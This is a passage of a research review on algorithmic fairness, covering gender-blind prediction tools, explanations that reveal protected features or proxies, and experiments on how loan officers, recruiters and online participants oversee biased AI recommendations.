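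About a quarter of participants hired at least one candidate they had rated as less than 50% likely to be a top performer. Where they rated both a man and the matching woman below 50%, 11.1% hired only the woman at least once and 7.6% hired only the man. Wömmel interprets this as a preference for hiring women. If that is right, changing the algorithm's inputs would not affect that preference.

Wömmel did not forbid anyone to use gender. An officer under a ban might bring less of its influence back into the decision, though the mock jurors' verdicts suggest that some would still return.

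### Whether people want what they cannot see

Some lawyers and psychologists worry that hiding information makes it more attractive. Liu suggested this was one reason "Ban the Box" laws had disappointing results, and the two hiring surveys were meant as a first test of the idea. The surveys' detailed numbers are more useful for examining this claim than their overall result.

In the first survey, 252 people chose between two real proofreaders in each of ten pairs. They had a 70-cent budget to keep or spend on information at one cent per item, and they earned 15 cents each time they picked the better proofreader. Of these participants, 24.2% bought the candidates' age at least once, and 19.4% bought their race and gender at least once. In the second survey, 402 people could also buy a candidate's score on an earlier proofreading task, and 91.3% did. The share buying age fell to 11.4%, and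 the share buying race and gender fell to 10.7%.

Liu reads the difference as exploratory evidence that restrictions increase interest in protected characteristics. But neither survey restricted information about race or gender, which participants could buy in both. The surveys differed only in the supply of better information and in the budget, which was a dollar in the second. Testing Liu's theory would require telling one group, but not another, that the law bars information about gender.

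Liu had also arranged the pairs so that the woman was always the better proofreader. Gender was therefore worth buying in the first survey, and people who bought it picked the winner more often. Its usefulness is enough to explain why they paid a cent for it, without assuming they were curious about a forbidden topic.

Rabinovitch, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is Not Color Blind*, found that people often chose not to see a candidate's gender or race, even when it could help them correct a biased test. In three experiments, 3,621 people, including hiring professionals, selected the best candidate using a test that favoured one gender or race. They could reveal each candidate's gender or race, or leave it hidden. According to an account by the Amsterdam School of Economics, the researchers told them about the bias and explained how to use the information to correct it. More than half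 still did not look. When the bias came from something like the time of day the test was taken, only about 30% chose not to look.

People who left the information hidden worried more about how they saw themselves and how others saw them. Their worry was realistic, because job seekers thought a manager who looked up gender was more biased than one who looked up the time of day. Liu's results are less different than they seem, since four in five people in the first survey never bought race or gender either. In both studies, most people avoided the information, at least when seeing it took a deliberate step.

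The loan officer cannot choose whether to learn an applicant's gender. Still, Rabinovitch and colleagues give some reason to think that officers would use gender less if they had to ask for it.

### Public support for blind algorithms

Most Americans say they want algorithms to be blind to race and gender. In 2020, Nyarko and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,009 adults to choose between two tools for predicting the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, one that used race and one that did not. Other participants made the same choice about gender. Among people who received no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 65% the gender-blind one. Each share comes from about 60 people, so the gender figure could be off by 12 points either way.

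Another group first read a short argument that blinding can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The argument about race was that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go. By this argument, three earlier arrests are weaker evidence that a Black defendant is dangerous, and a race-blind tool will overstate the danger. The argument about gender was that women commit fewer violent crimes after release, so a gender-blind tool exaggerates their risk. On a scale from −3 (strongly for the blind tool) to 3 (strongly against it), the average moved to around zero for both race and gender.

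Nyarko and colleagues repeated the survey with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, and the argument shifted their opinions about as much as in the original survey. Lawyers might have seemed less likely to change their minds, since many defend blinding on principle.

People mostly gave reasons of principle for their choice too. Many called it immoral to use race at all, and hardly anyone mentioned the consequences. Yet participants who learned that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants answered almost the same as those who weren't told about its effects. Apparently participants had already assumed that using race would harm Black defendants, and much of their objection depended on that assumption.

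Participants heard only one side of the argument, which probably moved them further than a debate would have. They also chose between tools without having to consider how a judge who knows the defendant's gender would use either score. Someone who supports a gender-blind tool because it will treat men and women alike may not have thought about an officer adding gender back into the decision.

### Legal limits on using gender

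Many decision-makers cannot lawfully use gender in a prediction. A US lender that included gender in its risk scores to stop loan officers from giving it too much weight would break the CFPB's rules, even if the plan worked.

Employers face similar limits. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores on job tests by race or sex, which is roughly the correction that Rabinovitch and colleagues invited people to make. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which Nyarko and colleagues discuss, New Haven had thrown out a promotion test for firefighters because no Black candidate scored high enough to be promoted. The Supreme Court sided with the firefighters who would have been promoted.

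The Constitution gives governments a little more freedom to use protected characteristics. A state policy that considers race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while one that considers gender need only be substantially related to an important interest. Nyarko and colleagues suggested that policymakers build one model with the protected characteristic and one without, and use the first only if the protected group would benefit. They acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was legal. Its legality has since become more doubtful for race, because in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in university admissions, their main example of a lawful race-conscious policy.

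A strict rule also has practical advantages. Nyarko and colleagues warn that making it acceptable to use race or gender would make deliberate discrimination easier, and they suggest keeping blind tools as the default unless policymakers have strong evidence for an exception. An outsider can also check whether gender is among a model's inputs much more easily than whether somebody had a good reason to include it.

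Lenders could instead try to change how the officer decides. Wömmel suggests giving people better information about how accurate a blind tool is, or showing them the protected characteristic only after they have seen the prediction. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment like Wömmel's. The officer in the example would also behave better after learning that the real difference between men and women is 2 points, not 10. But it would be odd for a lender to teach its staff how gender predicts default and then forbid them to use it.

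### Where blinding works

Blinding works best when it hides gender from the person as well as the algorithm. In Axt and Lai's experiments, it eliminated bias among people rating applicants. In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) set up an online labour market for a coding task. Recruiters saw either ordinary résumés or ones without gender and age. Those who could see gender were less likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Hiding it also encouraged more applications from people who did not fit the stereotype for the job. However, rejection after a blind process discouraged candidates more, perhaps because they could no longer blame it on prejudice.

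Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023), in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, describe blinding policies as rare and look instead for ways to get evaluators to blind themselves. Two obstacles are that people are poor judges of their own susceptibility to bias and don't recognise all the information that could cause it. For example, an evaluator may hide an applicant's gender but leave the name of a women's college in view.

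Blinding only the algorithm can also be worthwhile. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* argues that leaving out group membership can reduce an algorithm's discrimination without necessarily making it less accurate. Many different models can predict about equally well from the same data, which is called model multiplicity, so there may be a blind model that loses no accuracy. The blind lending model of Coots and colleagues loses little, although it still overestimated women's risk.

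Researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere found that job candidates viewed a hiring algorithm more favourably once they knew it was blind to characteristics such as gender, race or age. An employer that announces its algorithm is blind could therefore reassure candidates but make recruiters trust the algorithm less, as happened with Wömmel's participants.

All experiments with blind predictions so far took place online or in a laboratory. Chiplunkar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions*, registered a field experiment on a job platform that suggests wages to employers when they advertise a vacancy. The platform's standard algorithm uses the employer's preference for a man or a woman, and the researchers planned to give some employers suggestions that ignore it. They included only vacancies advertised for women, so every employer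 knows the gender that the blind algorithm ignores and can still offer less than it suggests. The registration contains no results.

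## Explanations that reveal a protected feature or a proxy

A loan officer who oversees an algorithm can reject its use of gender only after noticing it. Even if gender is left out of the data, the algorithm may still rely on a proxy for it. Many researchers and policymakers hope that explaining each recommendation will show the overseer what went into it. In experiments, explanations revealed the use of gender when they named it, but they rarely revealed proxies. They also often made people more willing to follow a biased model.

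### What a feature-based explanation shows

A feature-based explanation lists the information behind a prediction and how far each item raised or lowered it. For a logistic regression this is simple arithmetic, because the model assigns each item a number on the log-odds scale and adds the numbers up. In this invented example, the model starts from even odds and predicts whether an applicant will repay on time.

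| Item in the file | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Works full-time | +0.5 |
| Small loan | +0.3 |
| Works as a teacher's aide | −0.2 |
| Attended Bryn Mawr College | −0.8 |

The total is −0.2, or a 45% chance of repaying on time, so the model predicts that the applicant will be late. Without the last line, the total would be +0.6, or a 65% chance, and the model would predict repayment on time.

If the last line were "Woman: −0.8", any officer who knew the law could object to it. The line about Bryn Mawr can penalise women too, but an officer has to know that it is a women's college to see the problem. In Berendt and Preibusch's lending experiment, the researchers had marked the forbidden patterns in red, whereas here the officer has to find them.

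Proxies like this occur in real systems. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an Amazon résumé-screening tool that learned from ten years of mostly male hiring. The tool marked down graduates of all-women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon abandoned it.

### Gender and colleges in loan decisions

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when an explanation shows that a model used a protected feature or a proxy for one. Its 350 American participants predicted, with a model's help, whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers took the applicants from the records of the lending site Prosper and assigned them invented genders so that about 60% of the men and 40% of the women had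 repaid on time. One model used gender, and another instead used the applicant's college, which was a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges.

Participants judged ten applicants, five men and five women. The model always predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so its approval rate for women was 0.67 of its rate for men. About 60% of participants also saw a chart showing how much each item contributed to the prediction.

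The researchers then told all participants that the model approved women at less than 80% of the men's rate, which counts as evidence of adverse impact under US employment guidelines. When the model used college, about half the participants also saw how strongly each college was associated with women. The others learned only that a model can discriminate through features such as postcodes. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

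The table shows the changes in how fair participants rated the model, on a five-point scale, and in the ratio of women's to men's approval rates in participants' own decisions. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| What changed | Model used gender: rated fairness | Model used gender: approval ratio | Model used college: rated fairness | Model used college: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
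| Explanations added | −0.89 | −0.13 | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanations | | | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanations | | | −0.66 | +0.16 |

When the model used gender, people who saw explanations rated it almost one point less fair. Yet their approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower, or about two fewer women approved for every three participants. Their approvals of men did not change significantly. When the model used college, explanations did not make people think it was less fair, and their approval rate for women was still 7 points lower.

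Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions. Participants' written reasons support this. Without explanations, some judged colleges by their own idea of prestige, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, participants followed the model's assessment, and one wrote that a women's college applicant "didn't go to a good college". An earlier experiment on bids for rental housing, by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), found that explanations of a biased model's predictions made people's decisions less fair, even after they stopped seeing the predictions and explanations.

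People may also agree more with any tool that gives reasons. Because this model rejected more women than men, agreeing with it more often would reduce approvals of women even if participants gave no thought to gender. The approval ratio cannot separate the two possibilities, because it doesn't measure how much weight participants gave to gender. General persuasion is plausible because it also appears where no protected characteristic is involved. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that AI systems that explain their reasoning can lead to worse decisions than systems that only give a recommendation.

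Disclosure helped most when the model used a proxy. Participants who had explanations approved more women after learning about the bias. The increase was larger if they also knew which colleges were women's colleges (+0.16 rather than +0.10), but that difference could be due to chance. Without explanations, learning about the bias and the colleges made participants think the model was less fair but did not clearly change their decisions. They may not have known which predictions to reject.

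But disclosure mostly made up for the harm the explanations had done. Participants with both explanations and full disclosure had an approval ratio only 0.03 higher than those with neither (margin of error about ±0.07). A lender whose model uses a proxy would therefore get roughly the same decisions from officers who had neither explanations nor disclosure as from officers who had both.

The effect of disclosure is also less certain than that of explanations. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they measured the effect of disclosure by comparing each person's first ten decisions with the next ten, and no one made those next ten without disclosure. Everyone had just answered a survey question about whether the model was fair to both genders, which could have prompted some of the change.

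Many participants who recognised the penalty on women's colleges still agreed with the model or chose "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreement. Others could not remember which colleges were which. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In a sense this was right, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less reliably. Measured against those data, explanations made people 2 to 4 points more accurate, while full disclosure with explanations lowered their accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Following a ban on a predictive cue means accepting this kind of loss in accuracy to avoid discrimination.

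One remedy would be software that identifies the proxies. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, propose a method that matches people from different groups who have the same aptitude for a task such as repaying a loan. It then uses background knowledge to name the features that stand in for group membership in a particular decision. They demonstrate the method on examples from a German credit dataset, but not with people making decisions. Someone also has to supply the background knowledge, including a definition of aptitude that doesn't depend on gender.

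### Gendered words and job-related words

An explanation can also reassure people about a model that is as biased as one they would reject. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) gave people identical recommendations with different explanations. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, earning five pence for each correct answer.

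The researchers trained two models. One used words associated with the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then chose biographies on which the models agreed. One group of participants saw the recommendations with the words that mattered most to the first model highlighted, a second group saw them with the second model's words highlighted, and a third saw them without highlights.

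The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 people, and every error followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. Three female professors were labeled as teachers, and three male teachers were labeled as professors. The model that used job-related words and the one that used gendered words were therefore equally unfair on these biographies.

Participants gave the model with job-related words an average fairness rating of 3.5 out of 5, and the one with gendered words 2.5. People who thought the model less fair also overrode it more often, rejecting 52% of its recommendations at the lowest fairness ratings and 31% at the highest.

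These overrides changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers, but only 22% of the men. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 points to 9.7. Highlighting job-related words widened it, as participants went along with more of the stereotyped recommendations.

Neither explanation helped people tell good advice from bad. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 58.0% with gendered words and 56.9% with job-related words, and the differences were not significant. Schoeffer and colleagues found that participants who saw gendered words labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not those labels were correct.

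The design made it hard for participants to do better. Of the 12 recommendations that fitted the stereotype, six were right and six were wrong, so someone who overrode all 12 would have been as accurate as someone who accepted them all. To improve, participants had to work out which six were wrong, and a highlighted "she" doesn't help with that. Real models would usually be right more often, and then overriding every such recommendation would reduce accuracy.

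Blanket correction is also different from obeying a ban. A loan officer who sees that the tool has marked an applicant down for being a woman should reassess her file using the permitted cues. If the officer approves her because the tool was biased against women, her gender has still influenced the decision, this time in her favor.

The job-related words are the greater problem for oversight, because the officer has no reason to look further. Designers could exploit this. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research showing that people can design explanations that hide a model's use of sensitive information.

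### Showing which group the model disadvantages

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation in a parole experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Their chart showed participants how large the AI's overall ethnic bias was and which group it disadvantaged. They measured bias as the difference between the groups in how often the AI's predictions of reoffending were correct. Bars showed how much each feature contributed to the difference, and participants could point at a bar to see its likely consequences.

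In the other two experiments, each explanation showed only what had affected the prediction for one person. The parole chart showed a pattern across many people, so participants could know that the model was biased without recognising a proxy. Goyal's disclosure gave similar information, but only once, between two batches of decisions, whereas the parole chart accompanied every case.

The 48 participants were Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Each decided whether to grant parole on their own in eight cases, with an AI's recommendation in 16, and with both a recommendation and the chart in 32. Daish and colleagues calculated how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The average gap was smallest with the chart. The gap between male and female candidates also shrank, although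 the chart concerned only ethnicity.

However, a gap calculated this way tends to shrink when people make more decisions, even if nobody is biased. One extra mistake about a Black candidate creates a gap of 25 points when a person makes eight decisions, four about each group, and a gap of about 6 points when they make 32. The last row of the table shows the average gap to expect from an unbiased person with a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, which is close to the participants' accuracy in all three conditions.

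| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but this simple calculation suggests that the imbalance could account for the whole improvement. Giving each person the same number of cases in every condition would settle the question.

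The AI also had no bias for the chart to reveal. The researchers invented its recommendations so that they were right half the time for every group, and generated the charts with random numbers. A participant who tried to correct for the bias shown would have made their decisions less fair. The chart did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI (57% of the time with it, 59% without), so it is unclear how the chart could have made them fairer. Participants also found the tool harder to use with the chart.

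Telling overseers which group a model disadvantages is still sensible. It addresses the failure that Goyal and colleagues found with proxies, and their results support it better than the parole experiment does.

### Choosing not to look

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would see an explanation, but in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants chose for themselves. They acted as loan officers for a private US lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans. According to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's account of the study, they considered two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached it.

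Half the participants were to receive a fixed bonus, and the other half a bonus that depended on repayment. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoiding the explanation was about 10 points when the researcher had drawn attention to checking the AI for fairness.

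The difference faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial, and nearly disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so participants were not avoiding extra reading. According to the study's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the replacement was whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. The planned sample for this experiment was 2,500, large enough to detect differences of this size.

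Chan calls the behaviour consistent with willful ignorance. A participant who doesn't know that the AI penalised a borrower for being a woman can follow its advice, collect the bonus and feel no guilt. People in Rabinovitch and colleagues' hiring experiments also avoided information about gender, but they seemed to do so to avoid looking biased, whereas Chan's participants avoided learning whether they would profit from the AI's bias.

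When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to go against the AI's advice and treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Even after seeing that the AI had used a forbidden cue, roughly three-quarters of participants did not choose equal treatment. However, Chan's participants were not banned from using race or gender, while a loan officer who saw the same explanation would know that following the advice could be illegal.

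Avoiding the explanation did not protect people from blame. In another part of the study, participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation for profit. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the recommendation.

People also undervalue explanations when profit and fairness don't conflict. In a second experiment, Chan removed that conflict and asked participants what they would pay for an explanation of why an AI had rated a borrower as high risk. They then learned that the borrower had a two-year employment gap because of a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more useful, because if it showed that the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap, they would know the rating was probably wrong. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%.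 It rose by 23.7% when Chan took them through this reasoning.

A loan officer is in a similar position with a proxy. Knowing that Bryn Mawr is a women's college doesn't help until the officer also knows that the tool counted the college against the applicant. Officers who know about the college have the most to gain from opening the explanation, but Chan's results suggest that they may not realise this, and that a bonus for repaid loans would make them less likely to open it.

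## Recruiters and bank staff overseeing biased recommendations

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were online volunteers. Recruiters and bank staff make hiring and lending decisions for a living, so they might be better at noticing and resisting a biased tool. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. The Commission's EU Policy Lab announced the results in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluding that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

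The results support that conclusion, but they also show that the professionals paid little attention to either system.

### Real applicants and two systems

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 adults in the two countries to play job and loan applicants. To measure job performance, they gave each applicant five minutes to add up sets of four numbers, and applicants got 61 sums right on average. To measure creditworthiness, they told applicants that a loan of 100 points would grow to 300 and asked how much they would pay back. Applicants could keep everything, but on average they returned 108 points.

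The researchers then trained models to predict whether an applicant would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, making them blind algorithms like the one in Wömmel's hiring experiment. The researchers had first tried software that corrects for bias, but it did not work well enough for gender and nationality at the same time. The fair models still used age, which many discrimination laws also protect.

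That summer, 460 professionals made decisions alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Recruiters earned 4 points for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved, minus a 100-point wage. Bankers earned what one of their chosen borrowers repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30. Applicants received money only if someone chose them.

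Before choosing, the professionals rated how important each characteristic was and said which type of applicant they favoured. They then saw a summary of their own answers and, if they had an AI, a similar summary of how it graded people. The generic system gave men much better grades than women and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair system that relying on it would ensure they did not. Everyone was free to ignore the grades.

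The conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives an example of what users of the generic system saw:

| | Applicant A | Grade | Applicant B | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | ++ | Female | −− |
| Age | 18–34 | + | 35–54 | = |
| Nationality | German | + | Italian | − |
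| Education | Middle | = | Low | = |
| Income | High | ++ | High | ++ |
| Interview | Low | − | Low | − |
| Overall | | + | | − |

A recruiter who wanted to ignore gender and nationality could cross out those two lines and see that the applicants otherwise differed only in age, so nobody had to detect a proxy.

### How often the professionals followed the advice

When the system graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Gaudeul and colleagues had expected people to follow the fair system more often than the generic one, but found no difference.

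The professionals also rated the two systems as about equally fair and accurate, despite what the researchers had told them. Their answers about how much they had relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it. An employer may therefore learn little from asking overseers how they use a tool.

Ignoring the advice cost them money. The table gives the average result of the applicants they chose and of those the system recommended.

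| | Generic system | Fair system | No system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters: sums by chosen applicants | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Recruiters: sums by recommended applicants | 64.8 | 61.2 | |
| Bankers: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Bankers: points repaid by recommended applicants | 119.8 | 114.9 | |

Professionals who worked alone did no better than if they had chosen at random, and those who had a system did no better than those who worked alone. A recruiter who always followed the generic system would have earned about 84 cents more, and a banker 43 cents more.

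These gains may be exaggerated. The professionals chose among the same 528 people whose results the researchers had used to train the models, so the models may partly have memorised who did well. The generic models could have done this more easily because they also had each person's gender and nationality. That could explain some of their apparent advantage over the fair models, so the figures are weak evidence that gender and nationality predicted performance.

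### Whose bias ended up in the decisions

Working alone, the professionals slightly favoured women, although 51% had said they preferred male applicants. By the published estimates, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man with the same education, age, income and interview score. German professionals chose an Italian over a comparable German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals chose the two about equally often.

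The fair system removed the preference for women. According to the summary of the results, the generic system turned it into a preference for men, but in the detailed results this reversal was clear among male professionals and less pronounced among women. The generic system also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues say in one passage that this change was larger among Italian professionals, and in another that the system influenced Germans more, so it is unclear which group was more susceptible.

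The system reversed the direction of people's bias even though they barely followed it, because their original choices were only about four percentage points from an even split. At a lender whose staff had stronger preferences, a biased tool might reduce or increase discrimination without changing which group was favoured.

Whichever system they had, professionals who had said they favoured women chose more women, and those who had said they favoured Italians chose more Italians. The fair system did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italians. This fits the model by Gillis and colleagues, in which a blind prediction leaves a person's beliefs about the difference between two groups unchanged. The model does not explain why the fair system removed the preference for women.

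Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people override a fair system partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. An override can therefore introduce a bias that the engineers had kept out. However, these preferences influenced choices about as much among professionals who had no system, so the fair system seems mostly to have failed to remove a bias that was already there.

The researchers also tested T. A. Khan's 2023 argument that an unbiased system could make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a recruiter will hire the woman only if she seems at least two points better. Judging alone, the recruiter might mistakenly rate them 8 and 5, and hire her. An accurate AI would correct errors like this one, so the recruiter would see 7 and 6 and hire the man.

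If this had happened in the experiment, stated preferences would have influenced choices more among people with an AI than among those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues found no consistent difference. But these professionals hardly used the AI, so it had little chance to affect their judgement, and the danger may still exist where staff trust their tools.

The European Commission wanted to learn whether people who discriminate with an AI's help do so on purpose. Some evidence comes from participants who worked alone. They were about 3.5 points less likely to choose an applicant of the other nationality, and this gap hardly changed after the researchers accounted for participants' stated preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as unconscious bias, but the professionals may also have known about their preference and understated it because the European Commission was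 asking.

### What the professionals said

Thirteen of the professionals took part in hour-long interviews, and seven of them, all Italian, joined follow-up workshops. They generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even if these favoured certain applicants. A German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI.

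The answers came from a few volunteers, so they suggest possible motives but don't show how common those motives are. If professionals defer to their employer, a lender's clear instruction not to use gender might influence them more than a researcher's warning that a system could lead them to discriminate. An instruction to favour certain applicants might influence them just as much.

Participants also wanted guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Bankers in particular said they would trust a tool more after seeing that its recommendations worked. The drawback of accuracy feedback is that if gender predicts repayment, staff would learn that too.

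Many believed that they considered an applicant's characteristics in combination, while the AI added them up one at a time. The explanations encouraged this mistake by presenting each recommendation as a list of separate grades, although the underlying model, a random forest, can take combinations into account. An overseer who misunderstands a tool in this way may override it to account for something already reflected in its recommendation.

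Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations ask staff to explain their overrides and then check them for bias. The experiment supports checking but gives less reason to trust the explanations, because the professionals' accounts of how much they relied on the AI did not match their choices.

### Recommendations among equally qualified candidates

In an American experiment, people did almost the opposite and followed biased recommendations very closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 online participants to screen résumés for 16 occupations, eight of them high-status, such as construction manager, and eight low-status, such as housekeeper.

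For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him. Earlier raters had helped select work histories of similar quality for the four qualified candidates. All the candidates had male names, and their names and memberships of student or community organisations indicated their race.

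Participants had four good candidates for three places, so each had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The AI typically recommended two of the four. If it recommended both White candidates, anyone who accepted its advice and avoided the unqualified candidate chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

Participants made one decision without AI, then three with simulated recommendations, of which one was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group. Moderately biased recommendations favored White candidates as often as three real language models did when the researchers tested them, about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also reversed these rates to create an equal bias in the other direction. Severely biased recommendations included only one group.

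The table gives the estimated share of decisions in which participants chose two White candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| No White candidates | 9% | 14% |

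Without AI, participants did not clearly favour either group. With moderately biased recommendations, they chose White candidates about as often as the AI recommended them. When the bias was severe, they resisted a little but still followed the AI in at least 85% of cases. The direction of the bias made little difference, so participants were not simply using the AI as an excuse to act on prejudice.

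Some participants who dismissed the advice followed it anyway. In an exploratory analysis, people who said the recommendations were poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mainly White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended no White candidates. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed decisions by only 4 points on average, but severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may notice a bias more easily when it matches a familiar stereotype.

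### A bias test before the decisions

Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the others took it afterwards. In this test, people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and their reaction times are used to measure how strongly they associate, for example, White people with high status. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

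People who took the test first made stereotypical choices about 13 percentage points less often. For high-status jobs, they were more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates. When the choice was between White and Asian candidates, the difference was in low-status jobs, for which they chose fewer Asian candidates.

This is modest evidence for bias training. The test lasted about five minutes and did not teach participants how to avoid bias. Its overall effect depended significantly on job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's scores did not predict their decisions, so the test may have worked by reminding people of race. That could be useful, but participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to see.

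The 13-point effect is an average over all decisions, including those with no recommendations or neutral ones, so it also does not show that the test helped people resist a biased AI. Wilson and colleagues did not report a significant effect of the test on how closely people followed the AI. Even if the full 13 points applied to decisions made with severely biased recommendations, they would offset only part of the roughly 40-point shift those recommendations caused.

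### Why the two experiments differ

In the Commission's experiment, changing the recommendation from the strongest against a candidate to the strongest in favour had a cue weight of about 0.4 on the log-odds scale. In Wilson's experiment, the equivalent change for high-status jobs, from recommending no White candidates to recommending only White candidates, had a weight of about 4.5. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the weight in Wilson's experiment was much larger.

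Warning people about the bias is an unlikely explanation. Gaudeul and colleagues warned users of the generic system, whereas Wilson and colleagues told participants only that the study compared AI and human recommendations and tested whether they made decisions more efficient. But if the warning had made the professionals less willing to follow the generic system, they would have followed the fair system more than the generic one, and they did not.

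A more likely reason is that the candidates in Wilson's study were about equally good. When two people seem equally suitable, a recommendation is a convenient way to choose between them, and following it seems to do no harm. The applicants in the Commission's study differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had just stated their views on each of these. Seeing a summary of those views may have encouraged them to stick to their own criteria. Confidence may also have played a part, since the professionals who were interviewed thought they judged individual cases better than an AI.

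Recruiters often have several good candidates for a few places, and loan officers have many borderline applications. Wilson's experiment is probably the better guide to these cases, where using a forbidden cue is most likely to change the decision.

### After the tool is gone

Neither experiment tested whether people keep a tool's bias after they stop using the tool. If they do, a lender's staff might continue to discriminate after the lender withdraws a discriminatory system.

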